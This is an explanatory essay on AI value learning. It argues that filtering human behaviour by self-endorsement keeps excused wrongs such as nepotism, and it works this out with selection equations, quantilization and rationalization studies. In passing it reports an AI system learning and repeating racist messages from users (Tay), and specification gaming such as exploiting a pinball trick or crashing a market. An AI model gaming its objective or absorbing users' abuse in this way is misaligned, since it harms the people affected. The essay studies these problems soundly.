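# Learning only from endorsed behaviour, and why well-excused vices may survive the filter

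## Learning values from behaviour, and keeping only what people endorse

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human values. Its researchers want a system to learn those values from evidence about people, so that nobody has to write them down as rules. The most plentiful evidence is how people behave, including what they buy, say, build, click on and do to one another. Much of this is behaviour that nobody would want a machine to learn. One natural fix is an endorsement filter, which keeps an act in the training record only if the person who did it stands by it when asked.

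One objection to keeping only endorsed behaviour is that people often disown the wrongs they have no excuse for and stand by the ones they can excuse. An excuse here is a story, accepted by both the person and their circle, in which the act was permissible or even good. A filter that relies on people's own judgment may therefore remove outbursts they are ashamed of but keep unfair behaviour that seems respectable.

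Suppose a manager hires her nephew over an applicant with a clearly better record. She says he is the best "fit" for the team, and she believes it. Later, at the end of a bad day, she shouts at a clerk over a misfiled invoice and goes home ashamed. Both acts go into the data that a system will use to learn how managers behave.

### Copying acts and inferring aims

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, labelled "the expert". A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. The simplest record of the expert's behaviour is a list of pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is what the expert did in it. In one of the manager's pairs, a relative and a stronger outsider have both applied for a job, and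 she hires the relative. In another, a clerk has made a mistake late in the day, and she shouts.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, adjusts the policy to minimise the average difference between its choices and the recorded ones. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that this assumes the expert acts optimally. The procedure cannot separate what the manager did well from what she did badly, so a faithful copy of her would also favour relatives and sometimes shout at clerks. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that in every branch of the field, a flawed expert puts errors into the data and the learner can reproduce them.

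Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the aims behind behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers specify a reward function, which scores outcomes numerically, and the system learns by trial and error to raise its score. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) reversed the problem by starting with behaviour assumed to be optimal and looking for the reward function it maximizes. In the version that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, the reward is a formula with adjustable weights, and the algorithm searches for the weights that best explain what the expert did. For the manager, the formula might include an applicant's record, harmony in the team, and kinship, and the algorithm would look for weights that make hiring the nephew a sensible choice. This approach is attractive because an aim carries over to situations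 the expert never met. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction for general readers, quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Real people do not always choose what is best by their own lights, so most such methods allow for error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual model, Boltzmann rationality:

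P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here c is a choice, E[U(c)] is the utility the person can expect from it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows they approach the best available. On this model, a single shout in a year of patience looks like noise, while a habit of favouring relatives looks like one of the person's aims.

Even with that allowance, behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a person values. A reward function that gives every outcome the same score makes any behaviour optimal, and there are always less trivial alternatives. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Only further information, such as that he hates anchovies, can help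 decide between the two explanations. The manager's choice of her nephew likewise fits both a wish for a harmonious team and a wish to advance her family. Citing earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a more extreme difficulty, which is that a general preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out the hypothesis that people act anti-rationally, systematically choosing what satisfies their preferences least.

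### Why raw conduct is a poor teacher

One logical objection to learning from everything people do is that it derives an "ought" from an "is". Lying would not be right just because few people told the truth. This is the main objection that Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) raise in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* to "mimetic" alignment, in which a machine imitates human activity. They contrast it with "anchored" alignment, which ties the machine's behaviour to values such as honesty or fairness that need no further justification. A mimetic machine would be only as honest as the average person, whereas an anchored one would be honest regardless of how people behave.

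Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values closes the logical gap. Kim and colleagues accept that the inference is then valid, but they reject the premise. Research on human conduct has found that most people cheat a small but significant amount, and machines that imitated this would do harm. Kim and colleagues also argue that the premise is self-defeating, because people do not want to have the values they observe in others, knowing that they will observe bad behaviour along with good.

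Kim and colleagues' examples show how much a system's behaviour depends on whom it learns from. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn conversation from users, began to produce racist and misogynistic messages after users sent it many of them, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians kept politely to the right, but Kim and colleagues remark that the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York pavement.

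Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion about the preferences that choices reveal. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. Some want to see others fail. People who have had little all their lives may ask for little because they have come to believe it is all they can expect. A system that accepted such choices uncritically would learn all of these preferences.

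These problems don't rule out learning from behaviour if somebody can remove the bad conduct first, but it is hard to say who should. In a later paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) consider keeping machines away from behaviour that the trainers consider unethical. They find this reasonable, but observe that the machine's norms would then come from the trainers' ethical principles rather than from observed human values. An endorsement filter seems to avoid this problem, because the people whose behaviour is recorded decide what to remove, and the trainers' opinions about nepotism or shouting play no part.

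### Asking people what they stand by

Formally, the filter labels each recorded pair (s, a) with the agent's answer when asked whether they stand by it, and the learner trains only on the pairs with a yes. The answer is meant to supply information that behaviour alone does not. *Recommended Selves* (2026), which is about the algorithms that choose what people see online, takes from Schuster and Lazar the example of someone who keeps clicking on headlines about forgotten celebrities but wishes to be the sort of person who doesn't. The clicks alone cannot show that wish, so someone has to ask the person about it.

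Asking people what they endorse also requires an assumption. *Normative assumptions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, treats expressed regret as another premise a designer may add to tell values from errors. In its toy example, the premise establishes that a person values a sword above an iPhone, but it does not rule out an anti-rational person who wants the sword, tries to lie about it, and fails. A comment under *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses a related proposal, which would start from what people say about how they want their lives to go. The proposal assumes that people may be mistaken in anything they do but not in what they say on that subject. The commenter thinks this assumption is better than most, but possibly false. An endorsement filter needs a similar assumption, that people judge their own acts well even when they act badly.

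How plausible that is depends on when people judge their behaviour and what state they are in. Approval at the moment of acting is the easiest to collect. Social media feeds collect it with buttons marked "show more" or "not interested". *Compass* (2026), a design for such feeds, objects that methods of this sort assume people already have clear preferences and can state them on demand. The manager's case shows another weakness. She approves of hiring her nephew when asked as she signs the contract, and she may well approve of shouting if asked while she is doing it.

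Asking people for approval after they have reflected gives the heat of the moment time to pass. A month on, the manager is still ashamed of the shouting and still content with the hire. *Compass* uses the term "reflective preferences" only for preferences that emerge as people continue to consider their goals and values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines a quantity, D_refl(τ; θ_T), that measures a person's dissatisfaction at some later time T with τ, the course of events that actually came about. Here θ_T stands for the person's preferences at T. D_refl is high if the person would by then judge some readily available revision of events better, and low if they stably endorse what happened. The result can differ depending on whether T is next week or ten years away. Working systems already use this kind of reflection. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025),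 a language model leads users through a guided dialogue about their values before their preferences shape what an AI agent does. Such systems gather preferences rather than delete acts from a record, but they rely on the same considered judgement.

Idealized approval is what a person would stand by if they were fully informed and reasoned well. Gabriel discusses a similar idea, informed preferences, and notes two drawbacks. First, the designer has to correct the preferences that people actually show, so the method no longer relies on observation alone. Second, as David Hume held, information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including cruel ones. *The self-unalignment problem* adds that people have conflicting motives, and that reflecting on those conflicts may lead to many different conclusions. The paper describes coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's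 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, as "barking up the right tree" but still far from anything an engineer could train on.

The objection about excuses is aimed at approval on later reflection, because a usable filter has to rely on actual people's answers, and reflection is the step meant to catch their lapses. The objection also applies to approval in the moment, but that filter excludes little anyway, since it lets through shouting as well as nepotism. Whether it applies to idealized approval depends on whether the excuse survives the ideal conditions. Learning more about the applicants might not make the manager give up her explanation about fit, but learning more about her own motives might.

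### The objection step by step

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Wrongs differ in how readily an excuse is available to the person who does them.
2. Where an excuse is available, the person is more likely to stand by the act when asked.
3. The filter keeps the acts that people stand by and drops the rest.
4. The learner takes its picture of human conduct, or of human aims, from the acts that remain.
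5. Some of the acts that people stand by are wrong all the same.

Excused wrongs therefore make up a larger share of the wrongs in the learner's data than of the wrongs people commit. The filter removes the manager's shouting but keeps the hire, so the system is trained on the example of a courteous employer who favours her relatives.

The conclusion is about the mix of wrongdoing in the record. The filter adds no nepotism, and it may well reduce the total amount of wrongdoing there, which is a real benefit to the clerks. How far the mix shifts depends on how much endorsement rates differ, where an endorsement rate is the fraction of acts of a given kind that the people who did them stand by. This is an argument assembled from points that different writers made for other purposes, not an experimental finding.

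The filter keeps what people endorse by definition, but the claims about excuses are psychological, and the objection works only if people can excuse some wrongs more easily than others. Kim and colleagues (2018) draw on behavioural research to claim that people almost never consciously do what they believe to be immoral, and instead rationalize their conduct by describing it falsely, especially after the fact. Taken literally, this claim is too strong to support the objection. If people could rationalize every wrong equally well, the manager would have an excuse for the shouting too, both acts would pass, and the filter would leave the mix unchanged.

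Checking the answers against other evidence would not alert a designer to this problem. *Why we need a theory of human values* observes that different methods of inferring a person's values roughly agree in everyday situations, since people who regret something also tend to complain of it and avoid it the next time. The manager regrets her outburst, says so, and takes care not to repeat it, so every signal marks it as an error. The signals also agree about the hire, but none marks it as an error, because she feels no regret, voices none, and would do the same at the next vacancy.

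### Whether an endorsed act can be wrong

The argument fails without the claim that some endorsed acts are wrong, which is easy to leave unstated. A philosopher is more likely to contest this claim than any other in the argument. Harry Frankfurt argued in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) that persons differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. When he sides with the second desire, the craving is in a sense no longer his own. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), went further and made reflective endorsement the source of obligation. On her account, a desire gives someone a reason to act only if they can, on reflection, endorse acting on it. On a view of this sort, the manager's shame shows that the shouting did not express her values,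 and her settled approval shows that the hire did. A filter that kept the hire would be working as intended, and objecting to it would amount to objecting that she does not hold someone else's values.

An endorsement filter does not remove wrongs that people wholeheartedly endorse. G. A. Cohen, in his commentary on Korsgaard's lectures, imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and, on reflection, fully endorses the violence it requires. Kim and colleagues (2019) recall societies that generally practised and condoned slavery or racism. A filter applied to slaveholders would have kept slaveholding in the record.

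Frankfurt could accept this. He allowed in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that a wholehearted person may be thoroughly wicked, since his theory is about which values are a person's own, not whether they are good. Korsgaard replied to Cohen that the Mafioso stops reflecting too soon, because anyone who reflects far enough must come to value the humanity of others. If she is right, her argument vindicates idealized endorsement, which is what people would endorse after reflecting that far. But it gives little support for relying on a manager's answer when she is asked, a month after hiring her nephew, whether she endorses the decision.

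The objection relies on an independent standard more in some cases than in others. The manager would say that jobs should go to the best applicant, but she approves of the hire because she has a false account of why she made it. The hire is therefore wrong by a principle she already holds, and even someone who thinks that endorsement settles a person's values can agree that the filter has let through a mistake. A manager who says that family comes first, and who knows that her nephew is the weaker candidate, has no false belief to correct, so calling her conduct a vice requires a standard other than her own.

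Writers on alignment have suggested different sources for a standard by which to judge what people endorse. Gabriel also appeals to reflective endorsement, but he asks for principles that people with widely different moral beliefs could endorse, which gives the applicant she passed over a say in the matter. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), who set out their hybrid proposal in *Taking Principles Seriously*, hold that designers need independently defensible principles even to evaluate the training data. Expected utility theory, on which much of value learning relies, can't supply the standard because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress, it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. Someone who rejects every such standard can still object that the filter loses information or misreads motives, but not that it preserves the vices of people who know what they are doing and approve of it.

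## The arithmetic of the filter

To calculate how far the filter shifts the mix of conduct, write p_i for the share of the record that acts of kind i make up before filtering, and e_i for their endorsement rate. An act of kind i passes with probability e_i, so the fraction of the whole record that passes is the average endorsement rate,

ē = Σ p_j e_j

where the sum runs over all kinds. Bayes' rule then gives the share of kind i after filtering. It is the probability that an act is of kind i and passes, divided by the probability that any act passes:

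p_i′ = p_i e_i / ē

A kind gains share if its endorsement rate is above the average and loses share if it is below.

Biologists use the same formula for natural selection. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as q_i′ = q_i w_i / w̄, where q_i is the frequency of a type in one generation, w_i is its fitness, and q_i′ is the fraction of the next generation that descends from it. Here, endorsement takes the place of fitness. The formula still applies because it doesn't require reproduction. Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, which George Price wrote around 1971 but never published himself, applies one model to both natural selection and picking some apples out of a dozen. Each rejected apple counts as an "empty package", and so does a disowned act. Price remarks that a shopper who bought "selected" eggs would object if they had been selected at random,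 and he would not have used the word "selection" for a filter with the same rate for every kind of act.

The formula becomes simpler when it compares only two kinds. Dividing the share of excused wrongs (x) by the share of unexcused wrongs (u) makes ē cancel:

p_x′ / p_u′ = (p_x / p_u) · (e_x / e_u)

The filter multiplies the odds of excused to unexcused wrongs by the ratio of their endorsement rates. Good acts do not appear in this expression, so adding a million courteous emails to the record would not change the shift among the wrongs. The resulting percentages do depend on the starting odds. With a ratio of 8.5, excused wrongs that start as 1% of all wrongs end as about 8%, while those that start as 90% end as nearly 99%.

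### One thousand invented acts

Suppose a record holds 1,000 acts, of which 800 are good, 120 are unexcused wrongs like the manager's shouting, and 80 are excused wrongs like the hiring of her nephew. All the figures are invented, including the endorsement rates, which are hard to estimate in practice. People stand by 95% of the good acts and disown the rest.

| Kind of act | Recorded | Endorsement rate | Kept | Share before | Share after |
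|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 0.95 | 760 | 80.0% | 90.5% |
| Unexcused wrong | 120 | 0.10 | 12 | 12.0% | 1.4% |
| Excused wrong | 80 | 0.85 | 68 | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.84 | 840 | 100% | 100% |

The filter raises the excused share of wrongs from 40% (80 of 200) to 85% (68 of 80). The odds that a wrong is excused rise from 2 to 3 to 17 to 3. That is an increase by a factor of 8.5, the ratio of the endorsement rates for excused and unexcused wrongs (0.85 and 0.10). Someone who inspected the filtered record for misconduct would therefore find mostly nepotism.

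Excused wrongs made up 8.0% of the record before filtering and 8.1% after, because the filter removed 12 of them but also shortened the record by 160 acts. Wrongs of both kinds together fell from 20% of the record to 9.5%. A system that copied acts in proportion to how often they occur would favour relatives about as much as one trained on the unfiltered record, but would shout far less.

The two measures differ so much because the same formula uses a different average endorsement rate for each. Among the 200 wrongs, the average is 0.40, less than half the 0.85 rate for excused wrongs. Across the whole record, it is 0.84, just below 0.85, because most acts are good and people stand by most good acts. A small change in the invented numbers can reverse the second result. If people stood by 80% of excused wrongs instead of 85%, excused wrongs would fall to 7.7% of the record while still making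 up 84% of the wrongs.

The objection requires only that e_x be larger than e_u. The much stronger claim that the filter makes nepotism more common in the record holds only if people endorse excused wrongs more often than they endorse the average act. In a record of mostly decent acts, that means endorsing excused wrongs nearly as often as good acts.

Neither share measures the amount of harm, which also depends on how bad each wrong is. If every wrong in the example does one unit of harm, the record contains 200 units before filtering and 80 after. Deleting acts can never raise this total. Harm per act is a better guide to what a trained system might do, because a system that has learned from 840 acts can perform millions. On the same assumption, harm per act falls from 0.20 to about 0.095 units. It might not fall if excused wrongs were much worse than the others.

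### How much a kind can grow

An endorsement rate cannot exceed 1, so no kind's share of the whole record can grow by a factor of more than

1 / ē

In the example this limit is 1 / 0.84, or about 1.19. The share of excused wrongs grows by a factor of only 0.85 / 0.84, or about 1.01. Even if people endorsed every excused wrong and the other rates stayed the same, these wrongs would make up only 9.4% of the record.

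The limit is useful in practice because ē is easy to measure. A designer who cannot tell an excused wrong from a good act can still count how many acts passed. If 84% passed, then no kind of misconduct, including kinds that nobody has thought of, has grown by more than a fifth as a share of the record. A designer whose filter lets bad conduct through would naturally make it stricter, but this loosens the limit. A filter that kept only the tenth of acts that people endorsed most warmly could let a kind of misconduct grow tenfold, from 8% of the record to 80%, if every act of that kind passed.

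The same limit appears in research on a different problem. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment non-profit, announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for "quantilizers". Taylor was concerned with systems that pursue a stated goal at the expense of everything the goal leaves out, such as a trading program that makes money even if doing so crashes the market. In the version Carey (2019) tested in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the system ranks human demonstrations by an imperfect score and imitates only the top fraction q. It therefore chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators did. An endorsement filter uses people's approval instead of the score, and ē takes the place of q.

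Taylor also derived a limit on harm, which Carey restates and slightly extends. If the score leaves out only harms, and an average demonstration does H units of them, then imitating the top fraction q does at most H/q units on average. An endorsement filter cannot raise the total harm in the record, and it keeps only a fraction ē of the acts, so the average harm per kept act can be at most 1/ē times what it was before.

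The limit on harm depends on counting harms without subtracting benefits. Carey proves that if the score can also leave out benefits of any size, imitating the top fraction has no guarantee, because the discarded demonstrations may have contained the good that made up for the harm. With an endorsement filter, this danger would arise if people disowned acts that did a great deal of good.

Carey's experiments suggest that neither limit is guaranteed to hold for a trained system. In a video pinball game, players can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely, and Carey treated this trick as a harm that the score doesn't reflect. The guarantee on harm applied in this game, yet systems that imitated only the higher-scoring human play did somewhat worse than one that imitated all of it. Carey points out that a learner sees only a sample of what people do and can only approximate that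 sample. The factor 1/ē limits the filter's effect on the record, but training can add further errors.

### Harm and the covariance form

Shares are enough when the question is how common a kind of act is. For a quantity such as harm, write z_i for the average amount of it in acts of kind i. The average over the record is Σ p_i z_i before filtering and Σ p_i (e_i / ē) z_i after. Subtracting the first from the second gives

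change in average z = Σ p_i (e_i / ē − 1) z_i = Cov(e, z) / ē

The covariance, Cov(e, z), is the average of e·z minus the product of the averages of e and z. It is positive when people tend to endorse the kinds of act that have more of z, and negative when they tend to disown them. The share formula is the special case where z is 1 for excused wrongs and 0 for everything else. The covariance is then 0.08 × (0.85 − 0.84) = 0.0008, and dividing by 0.84 gives the rise of about a tenth of a percentage point in the table.

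Versions of this result are well known in the study of breeding and evolution. Robertson (1966), in *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle*, found that one could estimate the genetic gain in any character directly from its covariance with relative survival across groups of offspring. This was useful because little was known about why farmers culled particular cows, and the usual method of prediction was unsafe without that knowledge. Similarly, a designer can work out how the filter has changed the record from endorsement rates alone, without a theory of why people stand by what they do.

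Price (1970) presented the equation in *Selection and Covariance* as part of a mathematical treatment of "selection in general". His example from outside genetics is a course that acts as a filter. If students' chances of passing vary with IQ, and the course does not change anyone's IQ, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enter and those who finish.

In the later paper Price adds that the trait that changes need not be the one anybody selects for. If gold and silver occur together and silver is hard to see, a prospector who collects ore because it looks golden will also collect more silver. Someone deciding whether to stand by an act may likewise be responding to how respectable it seems. Any trait that correlates with respectability, such as favouring relatives over outsiders, then changes in frequency even though nobody has judged it.

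The complete equation has a second term, which Frank writes as E(wΔz)/w̄. It covers changes in the trait between one set and the next, as when offspring differ from their parents. An endorsement filter deletes acts without altering them, so this term is zero. It would not be zero if people could edit the record when asked about it. For example, if the manager could have relabelled "hired my nephew" as "hired for team fit", endorsement rates would not have captured the change.

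Critics have complained that the equation is empty. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology", and a paper by Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, which compares it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, a word he used himself in 1995, but defends it as a way of separating what affects the outcome from what doesn't. Both points apply to endorsement filters. The algebra shows which facts about the rates would make the filter's effect large, small or harmful, but it takes the rates themselves as given, so it can't show that people excuse nepotism more readily than shouting.

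### When harm per act would rise

Harm per act shows the use of this. Suppose an unexcused wrong does 1 unit of harm, an excused wrong does h units, and a good act does none. Each kind contributes its share, times the gap between its endorsement rate and the average, times its harm. The covariance between endorsement and harm is therefore

0.12 × (0.10 − 0.84) × 1 + 0.08 × (0.85 − 0.84) × h = −0.0888 + 0.0008h

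The first term is the reduction in average harm from removing most of the shouting, and the second is the increase from having slightly more nepotism per act. The sum is positive only if h is more than 111, so the filter raises the average harm per kept act only if an excused wrong does more than 111 times the harm of an unexcused one. At exactly 111, the average is 9 units before and after filtering.

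Beyond the threshold, the filter increases harm per act only slightly. However large h becomes, the increase cannot exceed about 1.2%, because the excused wrongs' share of acts grows only by a factor of 0.85 / 0.84. In this example, a designer who cared only about average harm would have almost no reason to worry about the filter, even if the excused wrongs were catastrophic, but would also have little reason to be satisfied with it, since nearly all the harm would remain.

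The figure of 111 is fragile because it depends on a gap of only one percentage point between two endorsement rates. If people endorsed 90% of excused wrongs, the threshold would drop to about 20. At 95%, the same rate as for good acts, it would be 11. It is easy to believe that losing a job to somebody's nephew does 11 times the harm of being shouted at over an invoice, but much harder to believe that it does 111 times the harm. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold never falls below about 7.6, its value when people endorse every excused wrong. If they endorse fewer than about 84%, there is no threshold, and the filter lowers harm per act whatever h is.

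Treating all excused wrongs as equally harmful also hides some of what the filter does. Frank explains that the equation can apply at several levels, so each kind of act can be treated as a population with its own selection. Suppose half of the 80 excused wrongs do 1 unit of harm each and the other half do 5, for an average of 3. If people stand by 95% of the mild ones and 75% of the grave ones, the endorsement rate for excused wrongs is still 85%, but the average harm of those that remain falls to about 2.8. If the rates are reversed, because people work harder on excuses for serious wrongs, the average rises to about 3.2. The table would look the same in both cases, so a designer would need endorsement rates by severity to tell them apart.

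### Filtering more than once

One round of filtering changes the record modestly, but small effects can build up. If the filter runs k times with the same endorsement rates, each kind's share becomes proportional to

p_i · e_i^k

After five rounds on the invented record, unexcused wrongs have almost disappeared. Excused wrongs rise to 8.1% in the first round, then fall to about 5.4% by the fifth. They fall once most unexcused wrongs are gone because the remaining acts are mostly good, and people endorse good acts 95% of the time but excused wrongs only 85% of the time. With an endorsement rate of 98%, excused wrongs rise every round and reach about 10.5% after five.

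Price observes that selection uses up variation. If endorsement rates stay fixed, a filter that keeps running will eventually leave only the kind of act with the highest rate. If excused wrongs are endorsed at a rate of 0.85, only good acts will remain. If the rate is 0.98, only excused wrongs will remain, but slowly: their odds against good acts improve by about 3% a round, so they would need about 74 rounds to make up half the record. Repetition therefore makes the objection much stronger if people stand by their excused wrongs more reliably than by their good deeds, and weaker if they don't.

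These figures assume that the rates stay fixed from one round to the next, which the covariance equation doesn't establish. Frank stresses that knowing the change from one set to the next is not enough to calculate the change after that, which also requires the new rates. The assumption isn't safe here. If the manager gives the same answer about the same hire each time, a second pass over the record removes nothing, because every remaining act has already received a yes. Repeated filtering has an effect only if people's answers vary between occasions or each round brings new acts to judge.

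The filtered record would gain new acts if a system trained on it produced its own behaviour, and people's verdicts on that behaviour decided what the next system learned from. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses such a loop, in which each generation of a model trains on a curated selection of its predecessor's output. When the models train only on curated output, the reward reflected in the curators' choices rises, its variance collapses, and the output converges on whatever earns the highest reward. This corresponds to one kind of act taking over the record.

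Such a loop follows the verdicts it receives, whatever produced them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers an attacker who tampers with some of the comparisons used to train a reward model on users' preferences, which then curates the data. The verdicts of people who excuse their own conduct would enter the loop at the same point, even if those people weren't trying to mislead anyone.

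A designer can restrain the drift by putting original data back into each round, as both papers include. Suppose that every new training set is half the original unfiltered record and half filtered output, with the endorsement rate for excused wrongs still at 0.98. The share of excused wrongs then stops rising at about 8.8%, instead of continuing towards the whole record. The drawback is that the original record also brings back the shouting, and unexcused wrongs settle at a little over 6%.

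## Wrongs that are done only when an excuse is available

The calculation of the filter's effect treated the numbers of excused and unexcused wrongs in the record as fixed, but excuses also affect what people do. The manager probably had "fit" in mind while she was still reading the applications. Without that reason, or another like it, she might have hired the better applicant, however much she wanted the job to go to her family. If people often hold back from a wrong until they can justify it, the wrongs they commit will tend to be ones they can excuse, even before anyone asks them which of their actions they endorse.

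Psychologists writing about rationalization tend to stress how easily people come up with implausible explanations for their behaviour. Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013), in *Rationalization*, point out that rationalization can influence choice only if people sometimes fail to find an explanation. In their example, a manager has the opportunity and incentive to commit fraud but cannot think of a convincing rationale, and so does not do it.

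### Choosing among the options one can justify

Cherepanov and colleagues, who are economists, turn this idea into a formal model of a decision maker they call Dee. Dee has a preference, which ranks the options by how much she likes them, and a set of rationales. A rationale is a story she can accept on which some options are better than others, and it may differ from what she wants. Faced with a menu of options B, she can justify an option x if at least one of her rationales ranks x above everything else in B. It doesn't matter if her other rationales rank x last. If ψ(B) stands for the set of options she can justify, her choice is

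C(B) = the option in ψ(B) that Dee likes best

Suppose Dee would rather see a film than stay at work, and would rather stay at work than visit a relative in hospital. One of her two rationales is that her work is pressing, which puts work above both other options. The other is that work can wait, which puts the hospital visit first, the film second and work last.

If Dee can choose only between the film and work, the film ranks first under the story that work can wait, so she goes to the film. If she can also visit the hospital, the visit ranks first under that story, and work ranks first under the story about pressing work. She can no longer justify the film, and she likes work better than the visit, so she stays at the office.

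Her choices break a standard rule of consistency in economics, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Someone who picks the film over work should not pick work from a longer menu that still includes the film. In this model, Dee's preferences stay the same and only her ability to justify acting on them changes. Kellogg Insight's *Rationalization in Decision Making* (2009) retells the story with a celebration for a friend in place of the film, and reports that Timothy Feddersen leaves open how a group decides which rationales are acceptable. The model takes Dee's rationales as given, so it can't explain why her colleagues would accept "fit" as a reason for hiring a relative but not "he is my nephew".

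The need for a rationale does put some structure on the options that Dee can justify. If B is part of a longer menu B*, then

ψ(B*) ∩ B ⊆ ψ(B)

Adding alternatives to a menu can make an option harder for Dee to justify but never easier, because a story that ranks the option above everything else on the longer menu also ranks it above everything else on the shorter one. Cherepanov and colleagues observe that she may be able to justify killing someone if her only alternative is to die, but not if she could take another action that avoids any death.

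Some familiar scruples do not follow this pattern. Cherepanov and colleagues borrow an example from Amartya Sen, in which a person is reluctant to take the most comfortable chair. She can justify taking the second most comfortable chair while the best one is there, but not once somebody removes the best one, because the second is then the most comfortable. The extra option makes her choice easier to justify, which the model rules out.

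### Excuses a good person might give

A rationale in this model can be almost any story, even one that contradicts itself. Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, asks for more. Her decision maker also has a true preference, written ≿, but will choose only what a good and reasonable person might choose. Let ℳ be the set of preferences that, in the decision maker's opinion, such a person might have. Each must rank all the options consistently from best to worst. For a menu A,

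M(A) = the options in A that some preference in ℳ ranks first

c(A) = argmax(M(A), ≿)

The second line means that the person picks the justifiable option she likes best. Good people disagree, and she uses their disagreements to get closer to what she wants.

Ridout applies this to a study by Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido (2012), in which people earned money by answering test questions and one member of each pair then divided what both had earned. The experimenters randomly assigned people different wages per correct answer. People with low wages and few correct answers tended to favour equal shares. Those with high wages and many correct answers tended to favour dividing the money according to earnings, while those with low wages and many correct answers tended to favour dividing it according to the number of correct answers alone. All three principles are respectable, and people tended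 to favour the one that gave them the most money.

In Ridout's own example, a person has $30 to divide with two others, one of whom earned more than she did and one less. She considers three divisions:

| Division | To herself | To the higher earner | To the lower earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | $12 | $12 | $6 |
| Merit | $10 | $14 | $6 |
| Equality | $10 | $10 | $10 |

She likes the compromise best because it gives her the most money. If the only alternative is the merit division, she can justify the compromise as more equal. If the only alternative is equal shares, she can say that good performance deserves a reward. When all three are available, neither excuse works, because someone who cared about equality would choose equal shares and someone who cared about merit would choose the merit division. She then chooses the merit division, which she prefers to equal shares.

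Cherepanov and colleagues discuss an anecdote about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a shop to buy an encyclopedia, found two and bought neither, although he would have bought either one if it had been the only one there. They suggest that he could not explain to himself why one was better than the other. Ridout's model cannot accommodate this because it requires rationales to be consistent. For Schelling to leave with nothing, the option he liked least, every respectable preference would have to rank buying nothing above both encyclopedias, and then he could not have justified buying even one on its own. Her model therefore covers less behaviour, but it supports firmer conclusions about what people want.

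### Changing the excuse but not the temptation

To test whether excuses influence conduct, an experimenter has to hold the temptation fixed and vary how easy it is to justify giving in. A leading case for both models is an experiment that Snyder and colleagues published in 1979. They asked people to choose between two rooms showing films, one with a person in a wheelchair and one empty. People disproportionately joined the disabled person when both rooms showed the same film, but typically chose the empty room when the films differed. The researchers designed the study so that a preference for one of the films could not explain the result. They concluded that people wanted to avoid the disabled person but would do so only when they could attribute the choice to the film.

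In hiring, a candidate's qualifications can provide an excuse, as the film did for Snyder's participants. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of decisions about jobs and college places, some involving gender and others race. In the one that Ridout describes, participants chose between a man and a woman for a traditionally male role. For some participants the man had more education and the woman more experience, and for others the reverse. Participants favoured the man in both cases. They denied that gender had mattered and cited whichever qualification he was stronger in.

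The studies by Norton and colleagues are the closest to the case of the manager and her nephew. Any one participant's decision looks reasonable, since a sensible employer might value either education or experience more. The bias shows only when the groups are compared, because participants who sincerely valued education more would have favoured the woman when she had more of it. Norton and colleagues argue that such reasoning lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. If so, many of the participants would presumably have sincerely endorsed their choice.

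### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

The most detailed figures come from *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016). People give less when a donation might do no good, which could simply be caution. Exley tested whether they also use the risk as an excuse. She had 100 Stanford undergraduates choose repeatedly between a sure payment and a lottery that might pay nothing. Each could go to either the student or the American Red Cross. The prize was $10 in the student's lotteries, and in the charity's lotteries it was the donation that the student had valued as much as $10 for themselves in a preliminary round.

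The lottery and the sure payment could both go to the student, both go to the charity, or one could go to each. The students had a selfish choice to excuse only when one went to each. The table shows how much a 50% chance of paying nothing reduced the value students placed on a lottery.

| Who would receive the lottery prize | Who would receive the sure payment | Fall in the lottery's value |
|---|---|---|
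| Student | Student | about 50% |
| Red Cross | Red Cross | about 50% |
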